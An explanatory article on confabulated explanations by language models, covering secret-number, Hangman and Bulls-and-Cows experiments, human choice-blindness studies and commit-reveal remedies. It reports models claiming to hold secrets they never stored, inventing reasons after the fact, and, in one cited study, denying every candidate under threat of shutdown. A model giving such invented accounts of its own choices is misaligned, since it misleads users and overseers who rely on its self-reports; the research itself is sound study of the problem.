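# Confabulated explanations in language model outputs when a request gives no clear target

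## What a confabulated explanation is and when a request leaves room for one

Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous collections of writing to continue text. Users often ask a chatbot about its own output: why it recommended one book over another, how it went about a poem, what it had in mind. The replies are nearly always fluent, and some are accurate. Others are confabulated explanations, which are plausible accounts, given without intent to deceive, that are not based on what they claim to describe. A request leaves the most room for one when it does not specify what the user wants. The model then supplies a choice or purpose that the user never gave, and may also supply an account of how that choice or purpose came about.

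*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a small example. A user tells a model to secretly choose a number between 1 and 10 and reply only with DONE. The model replies DONE. Some turns later the user asks which number it chose, and the model answers 7. Because of the way models generate text, no 7 existed anywhere in the system before the user asked for it, even though the answer looks like the disclosure of a secret.

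### How a model produces an answer

The model works from a transcript, which is all the text it has received and written so far in the conversation. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns the transcript into a large set of internal numbers, its state, and uses this state to compute a score for every possible next token. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the transcript. The computation then repeats on the longer transcript.

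Picking a token at random according to the probabilities is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much chance there is in the draw. If token i has score s_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T).

Suppose a model can output only two tokens, "7" with a score of 2 and "3" with a score of 1. At temperature 1, it outputs "7" about 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 62% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the top-scoring token.

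The random draw that selects each token is not part of the model's computation. The model's state and scores are the same whichever token is drawn, and the model receives the result only after it has been added to the transcript. The result is then a realised choice, an option that has been written down and affects everything after it.

If we run the secret-number game a hundred times with the same wording, at temperature 0 until the last question, every run reaches that question with the same transcript and so the same state. If we then raise the temperature for the final answer, one run may give 7, another 3, another 4. Shkolnikov argues that the runs cannot have held different secret numbers, because nothing differed between them until the final answer was sampled. He ran a version of the game on two openly available models, and their answers did spread across the options. Even at temperature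 0 throughout, the answer comes from a state that already includes the user's question, so it doesn't prove that the model chose a number earlier. A model may have the same strong leaning towards 7 in every run, but a leaning is different from a commitment, which is a particular choice fixed somewhere in the system before anyone reports it.

Reasoning models complicate this because they write out their working before the visible reply, usually where the user cannot read it. If that working contains "I'll take 4", the model has committed to a choice, at least for that turn. Whether it can see that choice on later turns depends on how the provider handles earlier reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers that described GPT-5.5 in June 2026, the user's messages and the visible replies carry over from step to step but the reasoning does not, though developers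 can pass it back in when the model is using tools. In October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, Anthropic's interface also removed earlier reasoning automatically, so the model did not see it on later turns. That had changed by December 2026, when Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explained that current Claude models could use earlier reasoning if the developer's software sent it back unaltered. The interface still dropped it in some situations, such as when a conversation moved from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5.

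The same exchange can therefore produce a true report in one product and an invented one in another, and the user can't tell which from the screen. When the earlier reasoning is no longer in the model's context, the model can answer 7 even if that reasoning contained a 4.

### Confabulation in people

The term "confabulation" comes from medicine, where Sergei Korsakoff used it in the late nineteenth century for a symptom he saw in patients with severe memory loss. Clinicians still define it by the absence of intent. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* applies the term to statements and actions "unintentionally incongruous" with the patient's history and situation.

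Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a 61-year-old man, C, whose memory had failed after heavy drinking. When asked how long he had been in hospital, C said two days, but it had been about ten weeks. He said his brother had emigrated, though the brother was visiting him every week. He also said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, which had been true thirty years earlier. His general intelligence had largely survived, with an IQ of 90 against an estimated 101 before the illness. On a test of facts about his own life, he scored 21 out of 21 for childhood and zero for recent years. C could still talk and reason, but he lacked the memories he was asked about, and much of what he said instead was real memory from an earlier time.

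Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulation, which answers a question, from spontaneous confabulation, which occurs without one. The distinction goes back at least to Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 described a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. Healthy people can produce this kind too, according to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*. Kopelman reports that spontaneous confabulation usually fades within nine months to three years, whereas he had found that the provoked form persisted in half of his Korsakoff patients. The secret number is a provoked case because the user asked for it. A chatbot would confabulate spontaneously if it recommended a restaurant and added, unasked, that it ate there last summer.

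In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson studied the question outside the clinic. Posing as consumer researchers in a shop, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings, asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality, and then asked why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. They cited things like the knit and the sheerness instead. When the researchers asked directly whether position had affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

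In another study, Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother lets her baby drown. Some copies lacked a passage about the messiness of the baby's crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect when the researchers showed it to them afterwards. Because the two groups gave such similar answers, both probably relied on a shared theory of what moves readers.

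Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies do not show that people can never report accurately on their own thinking. Philosophers also disagree about why people confabulate. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, describes two common accounts. One is that people explain themselves by the same inference they use to explain others, and that this inference sometimes goes wrong. The other is that they want to avoid the embarrassment of saying "I don't know". Keeling challenges the second account by citing experiments in which people made up reasons even after the researchers had told them that nobody would read the answers. She argues that people feel obliged to have reasons for their attitudes, and make them up when they have none.

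The stockings study has another weakness. Its four-to-one ratio shows that position influenced many of the shoppers, but not which ones. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a method that works on individuals. The researchers showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the fifteen, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps on the spot, or 13%. Counting everything they said in interviews afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. The similarity of the two faces did not affect how often participants noticed.

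Independent raters found no difference in emotional tone, detail or confidence between explanations for swapped faces and those for unswapped ones. Some participants praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had picked, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Some explanations therefore did reflect the original choice. Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), describes a repeat of the experiment with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

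Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of their result, on which even the explanations for unswapped faces are suspect. The data don't require this reading, because two explanations can sound alike even when only one of them comes from the choice. But the similarity does mean that confidence and detail are poor guides to whether an explanation is confabulated.

### A causal test

Clinical and philosophical definitions of confabulation tend to involve belief. Keeling, who notes that the definition is contested, works with the rough idea that a confabulator expresses an "ill-grounded" belief. Whether language models have beliefs is also disputed, so a definition that does not depend on belief is more useful here. The test is whether an account would change if only the choice, reason or process it reports were different. If the account would stay the same, it does not derive from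 what it reports.

The face experiment comes close to applying this test. When a participant who picked the blonde woman praises dark hair, the report fails because it follows the card in hand, regardless of the earlier choice. The remark about the smile passes because it fits only the original choice. In the secret-number game, the answer fails because there was no number to change. If the transcript had contained the line "your secret number is 8", changing the 8 to a 3 should have changed the answer, and a report that changed with it would have been sound.

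A confabulated explanation can be true. Suppose a model explains every edit it makes by saying that it wanted to improve clarity. Sometimes clarity will have driven the edit, and the explanation will then be faithful, meaning that it names a factor that affected the output. It is still confabulated if the model would have given the same explanation even when clarity played no part. Testing for this requires changing the factor itself and checking whether the explanation changes. Observing that the two vary together across requests is not enough, because the wording of a request can drive both. Many explanations are mixed, with one reason that mattered among several that did not.

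Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, define the opposite of a confabulated explanation. They call a model's self-report, a statement about its own states or activity, introspective if and only if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Their candidate for a genuine case is a report of sampling temperature, which developers set from outside and the model cannot read directly. Temperature affects which tokens are sampled, so the model can estimate the setting from the style of its own text in the transcript. Someone else reading that text could do the same. Comșa and Shanahan accept this because their definition deliberately doesn't require introspection to be direct or privileged.

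Their trials also show why one correct answer proves little. At a low temperature setting, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 correctly estimated that its temperature was relatively low. At a high setting, it answered the same question with a garbled denial that it had such a parameter. A report counts as tracking the temperature only if it changes when the temperature changes.

Confabulation also differs from factual error and lying. A factual error is a false claim about the world that can be checked in a reference book. A confabulated explanation may contain no such error. Sheerness is a good reason to like a pair of stockings, but it was not this shopper's reason. Lying requires more than falsehood. On the definition Shkolnikov uses, deceit means misrepresenting information the system has, with intent both to mislead and to achieve some objective. A model with no stored number has no such information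 to misrepresent. Shkolnikov also gives an example of a sentence that looks deceptive but isn't. If one coin flip decides whether a machine prints that it will or will not trade on insider information, and another decides whether it prints that it will or will not admit this, then a quarter of the time it will print that it will trade and will not admit it, without any intent to mislead.

An honest guess can give the user the same answer as a confabulation, but with a different account of where the answer came from. For example, "I kept no record of a number, but I can pick one now: 7" gives the same number as "I was thinking of 7," but presents it as a new choice.

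*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) separates coherence, whether the parts of an explanation fit together, from grounding, whether the cause it names is the actual one. A reader can judge coherence from the text alone but has to check grounding against the facts. When Chacón Sartori had models tune compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, the models often made changes that worked but explained them with the wrong mechanism. Their explanations were still coherent. Those explanations concerned software and hardware rather than the model's own workings, but in both cases coherence is weak evidence that an explanation is true.

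### Underspecified, ambiguous and exploratory requests

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a test of whether models ask the right question when information is missing, distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones, which people often call ambiguous too. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sharpened the distinction. An ambiguous request has more than one reading. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could be about the country or the American state, and either reading has a complete answer. An underspecified request poses a clear problem but leaves out something needed to solve it. For example, "Which animal am I thinking of? It can swim" has many possible answers.

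Huang and colleagues define this precisely. Let Ω be the set of all complete situations that fit both the rules of the problem and the facts given so far, and let Y be the value the user wants. If Y is the same in every member of Ω, the request determines the answer. If Y differs, the request is underspecified. Suppose the clue about swimming leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Knowing whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers will always identify the animal. The number of facts still needed in the worst case, here three, measures how underspecified the problem is.

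The wording of an ambiguous request tends to show both readings, but an underspecified request often gives no sign that information is missing. A model can then give a confident answer by "silently assigning presumptive values" to details it never asked about, as Huang and colleagues put it. In a long conversation, an early assumption also shapes every later turn and may not become apparent until the final answer.

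Exploratory requests have no stated goal or test of success. For example, Comșa and Shanahan asked a Gemini model to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model's description included the claim that it had read the poem aloud. There is no single correct poem that more information would help the model find. The user is asking the model to make the unspecified choices itself, and would find a long list of questions about metre tiresome.

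A gap in a request is therefore often harmless in itself. Problems arise when someone asks how the model filled it. In the animal game, the missing facts exist, and the person who set the puzzle can supply them. But when a user asks which number a model picked, or why it made the elephants gentle, the answer lies in the model's own past. The user can't supply that answer, and the transcript may not contain it.

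A model in that position can invent a past choice, like the secret number, or a reason for a choice that really is in the transcript, such as why it named one colour when any would have done. It can also invent a process or a history, with drafts, moods and childhood memories, or a pattern in the user's material, such as a rule behind a string of random digits. In that last case the digits are visible, so anyone can apply the causal test directly by shuffling them, asking again and checking whether the model gives the same rule.

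## Reporting a choice that was never made

The secret-number game is a simplified version of an example in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), in which a chatbot hosts 20 Questions and has to think of an object for the player to guess. Shanahan and colleagues argued that the chatbot doesn't pick an object and check each question against it, as a person would. It produces answers that fit its earlier answers, so the range of possible objects narrows without any one of them being the secret. They suggested testing this by having the player give up, let the chatbot name its object, and then regenerate that reply. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well, which is hard to explain if it had chosen one at the start.

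Later researchers have built on this argument with experiments, a theorem and some remedies. Their results show that a model can keep a secret well once the secret is stored somewhere it can read, but an instruction to choose silently doesn't store one there.

### Why every run reaches the question in the same state

Runs of the secret-number game can't hold different choices because they share one transcript and so one state. The transcript is the same in every run because the model must acknowledge the request with DONE. If it could use its own words, one run might contain "Got it!" and another "Okay, chosen", and that difference could affect what came later.

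The software that runs a model keeps a memory that the user cannot see. It stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache to avoid repeating work. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that these stored values depend only on the text up to that token and on the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If an engineer deleted the cache and recomputed it from the text, the same values would come back, apart from tiny rounding differences. A decision that produced no text therefore leaves nothing in the cache that could distinguish one run from another.

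A model can make a choice in its hidden reasoning, and that choice can differ between runs, but it is lost if the software drops the reasoning before the next turn. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, saw this happen in November 2025 when they asked Google's Gemini 3 to host Hangman, in which a player guesses the letters of a hidden word. The summary of Gemini's reasoning showed that it had picked GALAXY, and it displayed six blanks. When the player asked whether there was an A, the secret word in the reasoning for that turn was JUNGLE, and Gemini replied that there was no A. GALAXY does contain an A, but the player could see only six blanks and couldn't tell that the word had changed.

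### The same game with and without a secret

Shkolnikov compared the two situations using the open models Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In each game, the model received ten numbered options, each with a two-digit value, and instructions to choose one secretly and reply only with DONE. His software wrote the DONE and the answers to some yes-or-no questions in the model's place, so nothing random entered the transcript before the final question. The models' answers to that question were spread over all ten options.

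In another version, the instructions contained one extra sentence: "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then put about 99.9% of their probability on option 8. When asked for the option's value instead of its number, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases. Shkolnikov also picked an option by sampling and added it to the transcript. In about 99% of the branches continued from there, the model favoured that option.

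He also asked the models for their reasons. The models reported the correct reason when the instructions supplied both a choice and a reason for it (that the option was even-numbered), but if there was no reason to report, they produced one to suit whichever option ended up as the choice. All the conditions used the same list of ten values and the same target, so the exact percentages might differ with other lists, but the gap between the conditions is too wide for that to matter much.

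The experiment also affects how to interpret an earlier one. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly select one of ten numbers or objects and answer a second model's questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and used the copy to ask which option the model had selected. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its answer on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects, and at least once in every dialogue. Luo and colleagues treated these answers as measurements of an internal belief and concluded that the belief drifts.

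Shkolnikov found similar changes when no choice existed, but almost none when one did. His simpler interpretation is that the model answers each question afresh from a longer transcript, and that there was no earlier belief to drift. Both teams found that the answers hold steady when the target is in the model's input.

A test by Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, doesn't require the model to name its choice at all. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. In separate copies of the conversation they then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each. If the number is fixed before the question and the model answers truthfully, the chance of a "yes" to any number equals the chance that the model picked it. The ten chances must then add up to one:

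Σ P("yes" to i) = Σ P(secret = i) = 1.

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05 because they denied nearly every number. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a total of 1.085, which is consistent with a real choice but was probably an accident of the range. The same model's total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. Most of its "yes" answers were for 7, and at a temperature of 0.1 it said yes to 7 about 90% of the time.

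### An impossibility theorem and a host that escapes it

That attachment to 7 matters for the strongest theoretical claim about such games. Baldelli and colleagues consider a host who must choose a secret s from a set D and then reply to each question according to a fixed rule R. In Hangman, the rule gives the positions of the guessed letter in s. Let H_{t−1} be the public conversation before turn t, and x_t the player's next question. A public-only host draws its reply y_t from probabilities that depend on nothing else:

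y_t ~ π(· | H_{t−1}, x_t).

They then define two properties that a good host should have. Public underdetermination requires that at least one member of D other than the secret also fit the conversation until the rules of the game determine the secret. Hidden-state consistency requires every reply to equal R(s, H_{t−1}, x_t) "for some fixed secret" s. They prove that no public-only host can guarantee both.

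The proof uses two secrets that fit the same conversation. Suppose the board shows six blanks, which could stand for PLANET or PUZZLE, and the player asks for an A. The host must show an A in third place if the secret is PLANET, and say there is none if it is PUZZLE. Because the conversation is the same in both cases, the probabilities of the host's replies are also the same, so they can't guarantee the correct reply in both. A coin flip, for example, would be right only half the time in each case.

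A host that uses the word PLANET in every game is public-only, because its replies depend only on the public conversation and a tendency built into its weights. It has hidden-state consistency because every reply is correct for PLANET. It also has public underdetermination because many other words fit six blanks. A public-only host can therefore have both properties, so the theorem as worded is false.

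The proof has a gap in the case where the secret is PUZZLE. It shows that the host must fail for some secret, but this doesn't matter if the host never plays that secret. A sound proof must also require that the secret can take at least two values that the public conversation does not distinguish. If a host sometimes plays PLANET and sometimes PUZZLE after the same opening, its replies must depend on something that varies outside the conversation, which a public-only host does not have. Baldelli and colleagues may have meant to include this condition, since their task tells the host to choose privately, and a host with only one possible word isn't really choosing.

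The corrected result therefore covers only secrets that vary between runs of the same conversation, not every secret that varies between conversations. For example, a host could pick its word from a long list by counting the letters in the player's first message. Different players would get different words without the host using any private memory, but anyone who can run the same model on the same text could discover the secret.

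Shkolnikov's argument has the same limit, so he words it in terms of a "run-specific" choice. A model might settle on 7 in every run by the time it writes DONE, and then use that 7 to answer questions. Its later report of 7 would be true to a commitment, but one fixed by training rather than chosen afresh in that game. The transcript alone can't rule this out.

Real models name some words more often than others. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret word, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B named "planet" most often, and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B favoured "python". In a medical version of the game, two of the four models tended to name sarcoidosis, an uncommon inflammatory disease. But naming a favoured word at the end does not by itself exempt a model from the theorem. The model would also have to answer every earlier question as that word requires.

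### What happens when the game branches

To test whether models do this, Baldelli and colleagues played four turns of a game with a model and then continued it in separate branches. In the first branch, they asked the model for its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the conversation so far, and one of them was the secret revealed in the first branch. To pass, the model had to confirm that secret and reject the other four candidates. A model that had already given the secret away during the game failed automatically.

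The experiment included 50 games for each combination of model, task and type of memory. The tasks included Hangman and a diagnosis simulator in which the model plays a patient with a hidden condition and a trainee doctor asks about symptoms. The table shows the percentage of games passed with each type of memory: only the public conversation, all earlier reasoning kept, or short private notes that the software rewrote after each turn.

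| Model | Hangman: public only | Hangman: reasoning kept | Hangman: private notes | Diagnosis: public only | Diagnosis: reasoning kept | Diagnosis: private notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 | 14 | 82 | 56 |

When models had only the public conversation, none passed more than about a quarter of its games, so a favourite word wasn't guiding most of the answers. Qwen3 32B's low diagnosis scores came at least partly from a different cause, its tendency to reveal its condition during the conversation.

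The other failures varied. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate. In Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several. A model could also deny the secret it had revealed and confirm another. In the diagnosis game, any of these failures could mislead a medical student, who might reason correctly from the symptoms and then hear that the answer was a different disease.

Denying every candidate can look like lying, and *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) interprets it that way in a different game. Models in that game had to write down their selected object at every turn, so they had made a choice. They never denied every candidate when the instructions contained no threat. When the instructions threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen-3-235B denied every candidate in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. Those denials conflict with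 a written record, so deception is at least a possible explanation, but the models wrote the record afresh in each branch and may have switched objects before answering. GPT-OSS 20B played without any record and had not made a choice that it could conceal.

A host that always plays PLANET would pass the branching test, so passing does not by itself prove that the model chose a word in that game. The evidence is better for the hosts with private notes, because the researchers could read the word in the notes.

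### How a host with no secret can be perfectly consistent

Most players see only one branch, so they have to judge the host by whether its answers are consistent with each other. Kocakir and Ugurdag worked out how much that can reveal in the game Bulls-and-Cows. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and no leading zero. After each guess, it reports how many correct digits are in the right place, written with a plus, and how many are in the wrong place, written with a minus. If the number is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and the guess 45987 scores −2.

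There are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possible numbers. Each answer eliminates the numbers that would have produced a different score, and those that remain form the consistent set. If the host is honest and the player always guesses a number from this set, its median size falls to 3,864 after one guess, then to 542, 53.5, 5 and, by the fifth guess, 1. If the set ever becomes empty, the host has contradicted itself, because no number fits all its answers.

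Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a guessing-game host that never chose a number, gave each guess a plausible score and ignored its earlier answers. It had contradicted itself in 12% of games after two turns, 52% after four, 79% after five and all of them by turn seven. The first few turns look fine because nearly any score is possible early on. A host that took proper account of its earlier answers on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games, and one that did so on 80% of turns contradicted itself in 41%.

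A host that always takes account of them never contradicts itself, even though it has no number. At each turn, it picks a number at random from the consistent set, gives the score that this number would produce, and forgets the number. Let S be the set of all 27,216 numbers and C_t the consistent set after turn t. The chance of any particular answer is the share of the current set that survives it, so for a given series of guesses, the chance of a whole series of answers is

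|C_1|/|S| × |C_2|/|C_1| × … × |C_t|/|C_{t−1}| = |C_t|/|S|.

An honest host that draws its number at random before the game gives the same answers whenever that number is in C_t, which also has probability |C_t|/|S|. The two hosts therefore produce every possible game with the same probability. In the simulation, the player needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host.

Another weakness of Baldelli and colleagues' definition of consistency is that the improvising host meets it, because after any finished game "some fixed secret" fits all the host's replies. To exclude this host, the definition must require that the secret was fixed before the first question. Branching would detect the improvisation, because the host would name different numbers in different branches.

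A host that hasn't chosen a number can also cheat while staying consistent. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that always gave the answer that left the most numbers still possible. Its answers never conflicted, and games against it lasted 41% longer, averaging 8.37 guesses.

High consistency scores are weak evidence of a stored choice. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of 80 to 100 words with their attributes, told them to pick one secretly, and counted a game of 20 Questions as lost only if the answers conflicted. Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided conflicting answers in 95.5% of its games, and the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did so in 82.5%. Both models could have done this without picking a word, by reasoning from their earlier answers.

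### Five games against ChatGPT Voice

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played Bulls-and-Cows five times in Turkish against ChatGPT Voice, OpenAI's spoken assistant. A computer chose each guess at random from the numbers that still fitted ChatGPT's answers and read it aloud. ChatGPT said at the start of every game that it had picked a number, and in every game its answers became contradictory.

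| Game | Numbers still possible after each answer | Number named at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,864, 186, 3, 0 | 12450, which conflicts with all 8 of its answers |
| 2 | 3,864, 186, 18, 2, 0 | 46780, which conflicts with 5 of 6 |
| 3 | 7,020, 1,082, 220, 30, 0 | 63751, which conflicts with 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 6,864, 810, 167, 20, 2, 1, 0 | 34785, which conflicts with 5 of 7 |
| 5 | 1,272, 159, 20, 5, 2, 0 | None; it said it had forgotten |

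In game 4, ChatGPT's six answers left only one possible number, 73685. The player guessed it, and the only consistent reply was +5, a win, but ChatGPT said +2. In game 5, it answered +1 −3 five times in a row, which suggests it was repeating itself rather than scoring the guesses. Kocakir and Ugurdag estimate that it properly accounted for its earlier answers on well under 80% of turns, but five games give only a rough figure.

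Contradictions alone don't prove that a host has no secret, because a host can have one and still answer questions about it incorrectly. Huang, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o play a game comparing a secret object with others by size, weight and similar properties. Even when they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it contradicted itself within 250 questions in 145 of 200 games.

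The numbers that ChatGPT named at the end are stronger evidence. If it had kept 12450 in mind throughout game 1, it would have had to score every guess in that game wrongly. More likely, it produced the number when the player asked for it. OpenAI has not published how the voice product handles reasoning between turns, so this remains an inference from behaviour, from one account on one day.

### Giving the model a real choice to report

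Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that the problem is easy to fix by having the chatbot record its object, either in a monologue hidden from the user or in coded form in the visible conversation. The later remedies develop these two ideas.

In Baldelli and colleagues' experiment, a separate call to the model updated a set of private notes after each reply. The user couldn't see the notes, but the software added them to the model's input on the next turn. They typically contained the secret word, the letters guessed so far and the lives remaining. They usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the number needed to keep all the reasoning.

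Qwen3 32B passed 92% of its Hangman games with automatic note updates, but only 12% when it decided for itself whether to write a note. Ordinary memory systems, which store and retrieve facts from the conversation, helped little with Hangman, where their best result was 14%. They saved the rules and the player's guesses but not the secret word, because it had never appeared in the conversation.

Private notes make a true report possible, but the player still has to trust the host. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a scheme that removes the need for trust, based on a standard method in cryptography called commit and reveal. Before the first guess, a server outside the model draws the number s and a long random string ρ, known as a salt. It stores both where the model can't read them, and publishes the fingerprint

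h = SHA256(ρ‖s),

where ‖ means that the two are joined together. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length code. It is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. Ordinary software then scores every guess, and the model only passes on the result. At the end the server reveals s and ρ, and the player's device recomputes the code. If it matches h, the number was fixed before the game began, and the player can check every answer against it. Without the salt, a player could cheat by hashing all 27,216 numbers and looking for the match.

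The hash has to come from software that runs the hash function. When Baldelli and colleagues challenged Gemini 3 about its Hangman word, it offered to restart the game and print a hash. A model that only wrote out a plausible string of characters would be making up both the secret word and the proof that it had chosen one.

Kocakir and Ugurdag recommend that an assistant with neither tools nor hidden memory say so before the first guess and offer to be the guesser instead. When Baldelli and colleagues tried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in November 2025, all three began a game of Hangman and ruled on a letter as if they had a word. They admitted that no word was written down only after the researchers asked them to be completely honest and to say if they couldn't see one. ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.1, said that its claim to be thinking of a word "was role-play, not an actual stored state".

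## Giving reasons for a choice the request did not settle

A novelist asks a model to choose a title for her book, (A) *Harbour Lights* or (B) *The Salt Road*, and to reply with a single letter. Nothing she has said favours one over the other. The model replies B. When she asks why, it says it chose B because the title is concrete, memorable and suggestive of a journey. Unlike the secret number, this choice exists and appears in the transcript, but the reason the model gave for it still needs checking.

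### What merits can explain in a near-tie

Suppose the model gave A a probability of 55% and B 45%. The software draws a random number u between 0 and 1, then returns A if u is below 0.55 and B otherwise. In the novelist's conversation u was 0.72, so she got B.

The merits of *The Salt Road* may well have raised its probability to 45%, when a title like *Untitled Document 4* might have had 1%. They can therefore explain why it was a contender, but not why it was chosen this time, because it had the same merits in the runs that chose *Harbour Lights*. If the novelist repeated the request a hundred times, she would get *Harbour Lights* about 55 times, and the model would then probably praise that title for its warmth. The runs differ only in the random number u, which the model never receives.

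A title's merits explain more of the choice when it is much more likely than the alternative. If B had started at 98%, its merits would explain nearly all of why it was chosen, and the random draw would explain very little. With the original probabilities, lowering the temperature to 0 would make the software return A every time, even though neither title had improved.

A more accurate reply would be that both titles suit the book and the answer could easily have been A. The model may have some basis for saying this, because later steps can read the cached results of the calculation that produced the two probabilities. But *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a separate computation, which starts with the answer already given, produces the explanation. This computation is not guaranteed to use whatever drove the decision. It may make up a plausible reason from the letter B alone,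 much as Shkolnikov's models produced a reason to suit whichever option had ended up as the choice.

A reason is more likely to explain a choice if the model writes it before choosing. If the model writes "concrete titles are easier to remember, so B", that reason is already in the transcript when the software samples the letter, and it can make B more probable. The model may still have written that reason rather than another by chance.

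*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) simulates how adversaries might take over groups of AI agents. Its software drew each agent's action separately from the answer the agent had argued for, so the two could conflict. In the runs where agents' reasons were visible, the action contradicted the argument in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions by honest agents. Conflicts are most likely when the action probabilities are close to 50%. The software discarded the conflicting arguments, and in 11.0% of the 92,874 decisions the model wrote a new argument for the drawn action. A reader of the new argument would see no sign that the model had just argued against that action. The mismatch rate was only 3.3% in the runs with hidden reasons, so it depends heavily on the set-up.

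### People who justify the response they rejected

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the swapped-photograph experiment to written text and then tried a version of it on models. The human part involved 50 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. In each of 20 trials, they read a prompt and two responses and selected the better response, a task that AI companies use to train chatbots. After half of the choices, Wu showed the person the selected response by itself and asked for a justification. In four of these cases, Wu instead showed the rejected response, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

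Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%). One prompt asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer with the planet Venus, then saw the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this second answer as "specific and accurate".

Not all 182 justifications were confabulated. Language models compared each one with both responses, and Wu reports a manual check of their ratings. Of the justifications, 69 fitted the response the person had originally selected, 42 fitted the substitute, and 71 were too vague to match to either ("Good response. I like it"). Only the 42 were clearly based on the response shown instead of the one selected. The 69 resemble the remark about a smile from someone holding a picture of a solemn woman, because the original choice still shaped what the person wrote.

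Eleven participants objected at least once, and nine others never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% therefore measures how often people did not object, and it probably overstates how often they failed to notice.

### Models told that they chose the other response

Wu then gave 200 pairs of responses to fifteen models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model selected a response and explained its choice. Wu replied as if the model had chosen the other response ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that response stronger.

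In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 corrected Wu's false statement about which response it had chosen in 99 of 100 cases. In the remaining case, it accepted the statement. It had chosen Response B for trying to steer the discussion towards a solution, and had called Response A repetitive and vague. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear, and said that B introduced a confusing tangent.

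In the full experiment, nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases.

Wu also ran a version in which the models first gave only a letter, with no reasoning. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, most sharply in DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model showed the opposite pattern, and six caught nearly every false statement in both versions. In the abstract, Wu writes that removing the earlier reasoning "causes blindness to surge from near-zero to over 50%", which fits DeepSeek-R1 but not the group. Wu also concludes there that detection relies on "shallow text matching" but, in discussing the results, attributes this to only some of the models.

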